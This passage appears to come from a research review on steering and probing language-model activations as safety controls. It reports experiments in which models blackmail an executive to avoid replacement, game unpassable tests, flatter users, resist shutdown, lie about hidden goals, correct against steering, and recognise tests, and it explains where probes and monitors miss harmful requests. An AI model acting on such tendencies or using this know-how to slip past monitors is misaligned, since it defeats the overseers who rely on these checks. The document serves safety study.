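The most direct evidence that a broad direction can change an agent's misconduct comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling a given emotion, for 171 emotions. They then computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracting the average across all emotions. They claim that these vectors influence what the model does, but not that the model feels anything.

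In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team steered an early version of the model, because the released version shows too many signs of recognising the test. The steering vectors were about 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Edit | Runs with blackmail |
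|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

The same two vectors affected cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The share of runs that gamed the tests rose from about 5% when the team subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it, both at twice the strength used above. In one example, the steered model cheated although its written reasoning contained no visible sign of desperation for a monitor to find.

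An edit can look better than it is if the test counts only one kind of misconduct. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "calm" vector more strongly, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing the executive, and the test did not count this as blackmail. Whether an emotion is pleasant also did not predict its vector's effect. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, while subtracting "nervous" made it more common.

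Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, suggests that strengthening "calm" could reduce cheating on code. But in the full results, adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users when it shouldn't have. For example, when a user said that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, while the model steered towards "loving" told the user to paint with intention. A company that added "calm" to an agent to stop it from cheating might therefore get an agent that is worse at telling customers they are wrong. Subtracting these emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

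### Time horizon and shutdown

Of the dispositions researchers have steered, time horizon sounds closest to a limit on planning. Mráz and Shenk extracted a time-horizon direction in Qwen3-32B from pairs of answers such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They then asked the model whether to take some money now or a larger amount after a delay of between an hour and ten years. They used its answers to calculate how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent between the two.

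| Steering | Later sum needed to match $100 now (average over delays) |
|---|---|
| Strongly towards the short term | $834 |
| None | $267 |
| Strongly towards the long term | $112 |

Random directions had smaller and less consistent effects, so the direction does contain some information about time. But the edits were large. At the strongest setting, the added vector was about one to two thirds as long as a typical activation.

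Mráz and Shenk also tested the steered model on 180 requests for multi-day travel itineraries, and measured how many common-sense checks the itineraries passed. Steering towards the short term lowered the score. Moderate steering towards the long term raised it, but very strong steering lowered it again. Steering therefore affected planning as well as stated preferences, but a lower score doesn't show that the model planned less far ahead. It may have planned just as far and made more mistakes. Erasing the Sokoban agent's stored plans left the same ambiguity.

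A model's stated preference may reveal little about how it plans. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, and multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. They call this evidence "suggestive", and the quality of the answers fell when they steered harder. In a separate test without steering, they offered the model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline that only the first payment could meet. The model chose the ten-year payment about half the time, which suggests that it hardly uses its preference about time to plan.

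When a designer sets a cutoff in a planner, as on MONA's grid, rewards beyond the cutoff have no effect on its plans. Steering a language model's time preference doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it shifts an average over many answers and doesn't determine how far ahead the model looks in any one of them.

Persistence is another disposition that matters for control. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses written scenarios in which a very small model either accepts a shutdown or keeps a process running. A classifier detects whether the text is about shutdown. The system steers the model only when the text is about shutdown and the model prefers to keep running, and it searches for a suitable steering strength within a fixed limit. This selectivity is sensible, since an agent too ready to stop would be useless. But choosing between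 two written responses is very different from carrying out a task that a shutdown would interrupt, and an agent might resist shutdown in ways the classifier doesn't detect.

### Interventions during training

Steering works only while it is switched on. Other methods intervene during training, so that the finished weights don't contain the unwanted tendency.

One of these, preventative steering, adds the unwanted tendency on purpose. It uses a persona vector, a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy that researchers extract automatically from a description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that applying the vector during fine-tuning lets the model fit the data without shifting along that direction.

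Suppose the training examples are somewhat sycophantic, and the model would fit them best if its activations measured 5 along the sycophancy direction instead of their current 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to produce the additional 4. If engineers add 4 along that direction during training, the weights don't have to change to produce it. When the engineers stop adding it after training, the measurement returns to about 1, and the model keeps whatever else it learned from the examples.

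Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach. Engineers remove a chosen direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning, using the ablation formula given earlier, and then run the finished model without the ablation. Because the direction is unavailable during fine-tuning, the model learns to fit the data without relying on it.

Both methods require someone to predict which tendency the model will learn from the data. They may also face the nearest unblocked strategy problem during training. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way fits the data better, so if the network can represent sycophancy in a second way, blocking the first may only cause the model to learn the second.

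Gradient routing targets a capability instead of a tendency. During training, each example normally adjusts all the weights a little. With gradient routing, engineers label some examples and let them adjust only a chosen block of weights. If the labelled examples teach a dangerous skill, the skill should end up mostly in that block, which the engineers can then delete. For instance, a travel company could do this with examples of pressuring hotel staff.

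This comes closer than steering to limiting what a system can plan, because a planner can't use a skill that the network no longer has. Engineers also don't have to search for the right place to intervene, since they choose it before training begins. The main weakness is incomplete labelling. If unlabelled examples also teach the skill, the rest of the network will learn some of it, and a capable model might work out the remainder from general knowledge about people.

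### What else steering changes

The sycophancy that came with "calm" is an off-target effect, and such effects are common. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making two small Gemma models express a given concept in their answers. It tested up to 500 concepts and also measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. No method that edits activations made the models express the concepts more strongly than a good prompt did without also causing more side effects. In the larger model, one of the methods raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a common scale.

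Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. On prompts in languages other than English, the intended effect often persisted while the side effects grew, especially losses of fluency and relevance. The result may not fully apply to safety, because getting a small model to mention a concept differs from stopping a large one from doing something. Users can also override a prompt more easily than an edit they can't access.

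Steering a model toward an unrelated trait can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, which is the worst side effect for anyone trying to add a restriction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a finding that this effect grows when the steering vector overlaps more with the model's refusal direction. Removing the overlap helps but doesn't fully restore safety, so the paper trains a second direction to capture the harmful part of the vector and removes that instead. This reportedly preserves both safety and the intended effect.

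Side effects also depend on when the edit acts. Herbster and colleagues compared adding the same vector at every token with two methods that act only where a token's activation falls on the dishonest side of a threshold. One of these sets the component along v to a target value s:

h′ = h + (s − h·v)v if h·v < m, otherwise h′ = h

Here m is the threshold and v has length 1. This method moves a low component well into the honest range, whereas capping would raise it only to the limit. With m = 2 and s = 5, a component of 1 becomes 5 and a component of 3 stays at 3.

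All three methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 while the model was still instructed to deflect, and its answers remained coherent. Uniform steering reduced general capability the most and made the model repeat itself in longer conversations. The selective methods did both much less, although one of them also reduced Llama's capability somewhat when steering for honesty. Herbster and colleagues report that steering along the same direction reduced deception in a game with several agents and restored honesty in a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. This suggests that the direction represents more than obedience to one instruction.

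### Directions, curves and single neurons

All these methods add or remove a straight direction, which may be the wrong thing to edit. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes four months after January. The model's activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a loop. January and July are on opposite sides, so a straight line between them passes through the middle, where there is no month. A path around the loop passes through February, March and so on.

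The model's answers followed this geometry. When the team moved the activations along a curve fitted to the data, the most likely answer changed smoothly from one neighbour to the next. When the team moved the activations in a straight line, the probability jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any answer of the right kind. On questions about people's ages, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with differences in the model's answers, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

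Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time horizons also lie on a curve, and suggest that this is why strong steering lowered quality. But steering along a curve requires knowing its shape. Researchers can fit a curve to months or ages because these come in a natural order. Honesty and ambition have no such order, so an engineer would first have to find out which intermediate states belong on the curve.

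A single neuron would be a simpler unit to edit. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, which an engineer can set to zero. If the neuron has one function, the edit removes only that function, which the engineer can name. If it has several unrelated functions, the edit damages all of them, and a direction that combines many neurons may separate them better. Either way, a broad disposition such as honesty probably involves many neurons, so an engineer would still need to find the whole set.

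Yang and colleagues tested several methods, including some that steer along directions, some that steer with single features, and one that picks out individual units. All of them showed the trade-off with side effects. Methods that learned their edit through training tended to do better than those that computed it directly from the activations, so how an edit is found may matter as much as the unit it acts on.

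### Correcting a step and completing a task

An agent that uses tools has to get many small decisions right in a row. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered how seven open models chose between calling a tool, asking the user for more information, answering directly and declining. For the travel agent, a typical error would be searching for flights before asking which day the traveller wants to leave. A classifier used the model's activations to predict which kind of error the model was about to make, and the system then added a direction meant to correct that error.

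With the model Phi-3.5, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. The edit turned 52 correct decisions into errors, more than half of the 93 that the classifier had wrongly flagged, so it must have corrected 107 errors. Edits along random directions produced a net gain of 14, so perhaps a quarter of the benefit did not depend on the direction chosen. The results were much better with Qwen2.5-7B, where the edit corrected 92 errors and introduced 13.

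Moving a model away from one error can move it to another. In about 73% of the decisions where Qwen3-8B stopped making the original error, it chose the right action, and in the rest it made a different error. Li and Li therefore call a change a repair only if the model chooses the right action, decisions that were already correct mostly stay correct, and there is enough data to rule out chance. Results for two of the models looked promising, but there was not enough data to rule out chance.

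Even a repair in this sense covers only one decision. If an agent makes ten decisions, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others, it gets all ten right in about 11% of tasks. Increasing the rate to 90% would raise this to about 35%. Almost two thirds of the tasks would still contain an error, and some tasks that used to go well would fail because the edit changed a correct decision to a wrong one.

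Steering gave mixed results on another weakness of these agents. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that 14 models passed on plausible false search results in 68.0% of cases on average. Steering reduced this in some models, but only with careful tuning to avoid losing accuracy. Telling models to verify tool results worked more consistently.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

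A developer who adds a steering vector to a tested model may have to test it again. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce.

The proof compares the number of prompts with the number of possible activations. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion prompts of two tokens, and each prompt gives one point in the space of activations at a given layer and position. Longer prompts add more points, but the number remains finite, while the space is continuous. Steering shifts one of these points by a vector. The chance that the shifted point lands exactly on another is zero, just as a random real number between 0 and 1 has no chance of matching a number on a fixed list. Because researchers compute the vector from the model itself, the proof also shows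 that an exact match would require a coincidence in the model's weights that has probability zero under realistic assumptions about training.

The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that comes very close to the steered activations, or one that leads to the same output from a different internal state. In experiments on three open models, Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations and found none that came close. They conclude that making a model misbehave by steering it doesn't show that users could get the same behaviour through prompts.

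Behavioural tests run prompts through the unedited model, so they never reach the internal states that the edited model will be in. A company that tests its AI travel agent and then adds a steering vector for honesty has tested a different system from the one it deploys. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) therefore recommends that safety evaluations cover steering as deployed, not only the model's weights.

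Developers can do this by repeating the tests with the edit switched on, and they need to do so each time they change the vector, its strength or the layer. An advantage of capping is that earlier results still hold for any input that never takes the activations past the limit, because the capped model then computes exactly what the original would have.

### When a model corrects for steering

Language models can sometimes detect changes to their own activations, as they did when LawZero's researchers added noise or deleted activations. They can also act against a change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting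 and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still on.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered attempts, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 attempts. The comparison can't show whether size is the reason, since the models also differ in design and training.

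Most of this self-correction probably comes from the model reading its own text. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. But something else seems to help the steered model stay on topic after it corrects itself. Under the same steering, the text that followed the model's own correction improved about twice as much as text that followed an on-topic opening the researchers supplied. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%.

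McKenzie and colleagues saw a larger effect when they told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, which raised the rate to 14.8%. Companies already give agents similar instructions to keep them on task, and these could unintentionally weaken a safety edit.

The researchers steered models towards irrelevant topics, which produces obviously wrong text. Steering towards honesty or calm may give a model much less to correct. But if a restriction stops an agent from finishing its task, the agent may treat the interruption as another mistake and return to the plan that the edit was meant to prevent.

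## Internal and behavioural safeguards compared and combined

Researchers usually compare steering methods with one another, but a company that already trains its models to be safe and filters their answers needs to know whether an internal intervention works better than those safeguards or adds anything to them. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares internal and behavioural safeguards on the same models with the same data.

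### Preference training and steering

The team started with 5,406 examples, each pairing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. They used these pairs to train four methods on three open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training. It is a behavioural safeguard because it adjusts the weights to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. The other three steered activations while the model ran. Two added a fixed direction, one taken from the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations and the other from the weights of a probe. The third, called Flow, trained a small network to predict, for each activation, which way to move it to make it more like those from safe answers.

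The team measured how often two types of adversarial prompt, A and B, got the models to give harmful help. They then trained the models further on 20,000 harmless examples and tested again, without repeating DPO or recomputing the steering. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Type A succeeds: before → after | Type B succeeds: before → after | Harmless requests refused: before → after |
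|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard added | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| Difference of averages | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe direction | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

DPO gave by far the strongest protection, but harmless training undid much of it. The models without an added safeguard also became much easier to misuse after this training, and DPO still beat every steering method. The results therefore do not show that steering lasts longer than DPO.

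The two fixed directions had almost no effect. The added vectors had a length of only 1, which may have been too small relative to the activations. Later tests used other layers and lengths of up to 4, but no setting lowered the success rate by more than about 9 points. At one layer of the Llama model, longer vectors raised the rate from 38.8% to 61.8%, so adding that direction had a substantial effect, but the opposite of the intended one. The difference between safe and unsafe text may not be what makes a model refuse.

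The evidence for Flow is stronger when data are scarce. On the smallest model, it matched or beat DPO in some tests with few but carefully filtered pairs. But with Flow, the model also refused more harmless requests, and its average score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.9% to 61.6%.

### Probes and text monitors

A probe can trigger an internal intervention or a stop, but it is not itself an internal intervention. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful.

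Guan and colleagues tested text monitors and probes on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen safe one. They also ran the monitors while the model was still writing. The table shows both text monitors and the two best of the four probes. The rolling probe averages its score over each run of 16 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average.

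| Monitor | AUROC on full answers | Harmful answers caught during writing | Median point of first alarm | Safe answers that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% of the way through | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned 7B model (text) | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |

The text monitors were more accurate on full answers, and Qwen3Guard caught the most harm while answers were still being written. The rolling probe caught almost as much with fewer false alarms, and Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation. The difference is this large only if the probe reads activations that the model has already computed for its own answer.

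Probes did better than text monitors in a test on agents. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, told agents to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, filled in the answer, and applied a probe trained on 152,980 examples of true and false statements. On one set of tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. The gap was wider when false alarms were limited to 1% of innocent steps. At that rate, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a strong text monitor. The text monitors received the agent's actions but not its reasoning, which would probably have helped them.

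*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) left open whether activations can reveal dangers that text cannot. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one has it, so the text of the denials doesn't show which model is lying. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest answers. Across eight such models, however, the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" to a follow-up question did about as well as the probe (median AUROCs of 91.3% and 90.8%). Developers may therefore be able to get much of this information from a model's outputs, if they ask the right question and look at the probabilities as well as the words.

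### Blocking answers when a probe raises an alarm

Guan and colleagues also used the rolling probe to block answers. If a finished answer scored above a threshold, software replaced it with a fixed refusal. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, averaged over both types of adversarial prompt.

| First safeguard | Before harmless training: alone → with blocking | After harmless training: alone → with blocking |
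|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.8% → 2.1% | 50.0% → 4.2% |
| Flow | 15.7% → 3.8% | 63.9% → 5.6% |

Blocking more than restored the protection that harmless training had removed, and it raised refusals of harmless requests by less than 2 points. But training the 32-billion-parameter model with DPO would have cost too much, so the team ran the smaller model's finished conversations through the larger one and probed the larger model's activations. The blocker therefore used only the text of the model it protected, which makes it a behavioural safeguard, and it lost its cost advantage.

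Text monitors could serve the same purpose as the probe. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO, blocking with either the probe or the text monitor Qwen3Guard cut the success rate of type A prompts from 18.5% to 2.2%. For type B prompts, the probe cut the rate from 9.6% to 3.5%, and Qwen3Guard cut it to 1.6%.

The team also tried responding to an alarm with an internal intervention, running Flow again at greater strength. This sometimes made harmful answers more common, while blocking made them rarer in every case. Asking the model to rewrite the flagged answer worked as well as blocking on the 14-billion-parameter model with DPO, but worked less reliably on other models.

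The team did not test blocking on a model with no other safeguard, so a company that already has an output filter cannot learn from these results what steering would add. They show only what the filter adds to steering. They do show that the choice of first safeguard matters less once a good blocker is in place. After harmless training, DPO led Flow by 13.9 points without blocking and by 1.4 points with it.

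A probe on the guarded model itself could act before the answer is finished. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that lets a probe stop a model before it writes its next token. When a server handles many users at once, the stop comes at least one token late. If the probe takes too long, the operator can choose to have the software let the model continue unchecked or end the request.

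Timing matters more for agents than for chatbots. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out that a warning at the end of a task comes too late to stop actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes to end an agent's run early when it seems likely to fail, while keeping a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded. This saves computation, but it isn't designed to stop a harmful plan that is likely to succeed.

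### Steering an agent towards stopping

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, combined a probe-like signal with steering in agents that operate a screen. They gave the agents instructions that made no sense, such as clicking the red button when every button was blue. The agents should have ended the task and reported the problem, but most carried on. Some never checked the instruction, while others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway, much as the grid agent walked into walls it had correctly reported.

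The team's system, ConflictGuard, first prompts the agent to check that the instruction is possible. It then compares the agent's activation, just before it chooses an action, with two directions that represent different kinds of conflict. If the cosine similarity with either one passes a threshold, the system steers:

h′ = h + mαv

Here m is 1 if the system detects a conflict and 0 otherwise. The direction v comes from activations recorded with the agent's answer set to "terminate" and with it set to a click.

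Across five agents, a system combining a prompt with detection and steering raised the share of impossible instructions handled correctly from 6.91% to 58.63%, while success on ordinary instructions fell only from 75.77% to 73.15%. The prompt alone raised the share for impossible instructions to about 28%, so detection and steering together added roughly another 30 points. For one agent, UI-Venus, the prompt alone raised this share only from 1.4% to 3.1%, while the full system raised it to 55.4%. This is good evidence that an internal intervention can add to a behavioural safeguard.

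The improvement depends on steering selectively. Steering on every input reduced success on ordinary instructions from 70.8% to 46.2% for one agent and from 76.8% to 29.2% for another. The system helped less when a conflict appeared only after several steps. In 50 such tasks, one agent stopped correctly in 2% without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with the full system.

ConflictGuard's steering makes the agent more likely to stop but doesn't force it to. Agents still performed the requested type of action in about a third of the impossible cases. Ordinary software could instead use the same conflict signal to halt the agent. None of the ablation tests tried this, so they don't show whether steering works better.

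The same question arises for related methods. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) trains a probe to classify whether each action of a command-line agent is harmful before the agent takes it, and uses such signals for steering. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that controls whether the model calls a tool or answers in text. Steering along this direction might keep an agent from acting, but withholding the tool would certainly do so.

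### When two safeguards add up

Layering safeguards works very well if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion, but if they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

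The table shows what happens with two safeguards, an internal one and a filter on actions, that each miss 10% of harmful attempts.

| | Filter catches the attempt | Filter misses the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal safeguard catches it** | Independent: 81%. Coinciding: 90% | Independent: 9%. Coinciding: 0% |
| **Internal safeguard misses it** | Independent: 9%. Coinciding: 0% | **Independent: 1%. Coinciding: 10%** |

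Most real pairs probably fall between these cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + ρ × 9%, so a modest correlation of 0.28 would raise it from 1% to about 3.5%.

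Gorbett and colleagues compared models' text answers with probes that read the models' activations to judge whether claims were true. For 13.3% of false claims, two models' text answers both accepted the claim, compared with 9.1% for two models' probes. The probes did better because each was more accurate. Reading activations did not make errors more independent, as the average correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for text answers. However, the study paired probes with probes and text with text, whereas a developer would more likely pair a probe with a text monitor.

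In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the pairing of a probe with a text classifier on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information from a model. The probe and the text classifier agreed less on how to rank the exchanges than two text classifiers did. A weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores let through fewer harmful answers than either score alone. The team chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well. These results suggest that the probe and the classifier made different mistakes, though a correlation between rankings does not measure how often both missed the same harmful answer.

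Guan and colleagues' results give a partial measure of the overlap between DPO and the blocking probe. Before harmless training, the probe missed about 36% (2.1 ÷ 5.8) of the harmful answers that got past DPO. After that training, it missed about 8% (4.2 ÷ 50.0). If it had missed only 8% before training too, the pair would have let through 0.5% of attempts instead of 2.1%. The few answers that got past DPO at its strongest were also the hardest for the probe to catch. A developer who measures a monitor on an unprotected model could therefore overestimate how well it will work in combination with DPO.

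Dung and Mai compare methods by argument instead of measurement. They judge that, of seven conditions that could defeat a safety method, five apply to training on human feedback. Only two apply to representation engineering, which includes steering, and both are among those five. In one, a model learns early in its development to hide its aims, and in the other, safety training generalises in dangerous ways. If they are right, steering adds most where people can't judge a model's answers well, and least where the model is already deceiving its developers.

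### Safeguards against repeated attempts

All these experiments count harmful answers, false statements, hidden side tasks or failed instructions. None measures whether an edit limits optimisation, because none varies how many plans a system considers or how strongly it selects among them. Guan and colleagues also did not adapt their adversarial prompts to the safeguards.

This matters because a system that searches can try again, as the maximiser did with the filter that missed ten plans. Suppose an agent keeps proposing different harmful plans until one gets through, and each plan has the same independent chance of getting through.

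| Harmful plans tried | One safeguard that misses 10% | Two independent safeguards that each miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Even if the two safeguards fail independently, adding the second only makes the agent need about ten times as many attempts. An edit that restricted optimisation would reduce the number of plans the agent tries. If it limited the agent to ten plans instead of a hundred, the risk with two safeguards would fall from 63% to 10%.

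Researchers could test for this by running the same agent with a filter, an internal edit, both, or neither, while giving it more and more time to search. If the edit only makes harmful plans rarer, extra search should gradually overcome it. If the edit limits the search itself, the rate at which harmful plans get through should level off.

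## What developers report from released systems

Most of the experiments so far used open models, which anyone can edit. The companies that sell the most capable models keep the weights private, so the public learns about the insides of those models mainly from the companies' papers and from system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model before release.

A company can read a model's activations while customers use it, edit them in tests before release, or edit them while customers use it. Only editing during use restricts the released product by changing its internal computation.

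### Probes that read live traffic

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described probes meant to detect users who want dangerous help from a commercial model. Anthropic's probe covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's covers cyberattacks.

Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model writes, a linear probe scores every token from the activations of all the layers. A running average smooths the scores, so one odd token can't set off an alarm. If the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, which is a fine-tuned copy of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a combined score:

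final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless history of chemistry, and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The team's formula gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can learn not to flag the opening.

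The probe needs little computation because it reuses the model's own activations. The team estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The table compares the finished system with three that use only text classifiers. An approach counts as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

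| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Customers' queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last failure rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. If the new system were no better than the two classifiers in sequence, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding one failure or none. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found no approach that worked on all eight questions. Specialists outside the testing programme did eventually find such approaches against the two classifiers.

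The refusal rate for the new system comes from a month of real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier, and about one in 110 of those exchanges ended in a refusal. The classifier's second check is needed partly because the probe raised more false alarms than the text classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

### When the inputs change

A probe learns from examples, and customers may send requests quite unlike them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests how well probes cope with this difference, using probes that read users' requests at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattacks are hard to monitor for because defenders ask much the same questions as attackers.

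The team trained the probes in the table without any long texts. The simplest averages its score over all tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most in the average. The probe the team selected for further tests takes such weighted averages over runs of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a text monitor.

| Input | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
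|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests: flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions: flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmful short requests: missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long texts: missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns: missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmful requests rewritten to get past monitors: missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

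On short requests the linear probe looked only a little worse than the others, and a developer who tested it only on those might well have released it. On long texts it missed almost everything, because averaging over the whole text hides a few high-scoring tokens. If ten tokens in a text of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average over the whole text is −0.94, while the highest average over ten tokens is 5. The team could also have solved the problem by training on long texts, which reduced an attention probe's misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

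The new design helped much less with the other two kinds of changed input. The selected probe still missed more than two fifths of the rewritten requests and about a quarter of the harmful multi-turn conversations, even though its training data included some such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both, at more than 10,000 times the cost. Using Flash for only the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, but the uncertainty ranges are wide.

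Even a low rate of false alarms matters when few requests are harmful. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. At its rates for short requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 78 would be real. A company that refused every flagged request would annoy many customers, which is why both teams send doubtful cases to a language model.

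Google has put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues report error rates from test sets but none from the live product.

These systems show that developers can read activations at commercial scale. A refusal or other response to an alarm is still an action-level restriction. Both teams trained their probes on dangerous requests. If a user asked the travel agent for an ordinary booking and the agent pursued a harmful plan of its own, the probes would not have been trained to detect that plan.

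### Suppressing test awareness before release

Developers also use a model's internals to check whether they can trust their test results. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with customers. More realistic tests may not solve this, because a capable model may recognise those too.

One way to detect that a model recognises a test is to read its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model took a situation for a test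 without saying so. The reward does not require the descriptions to be true, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

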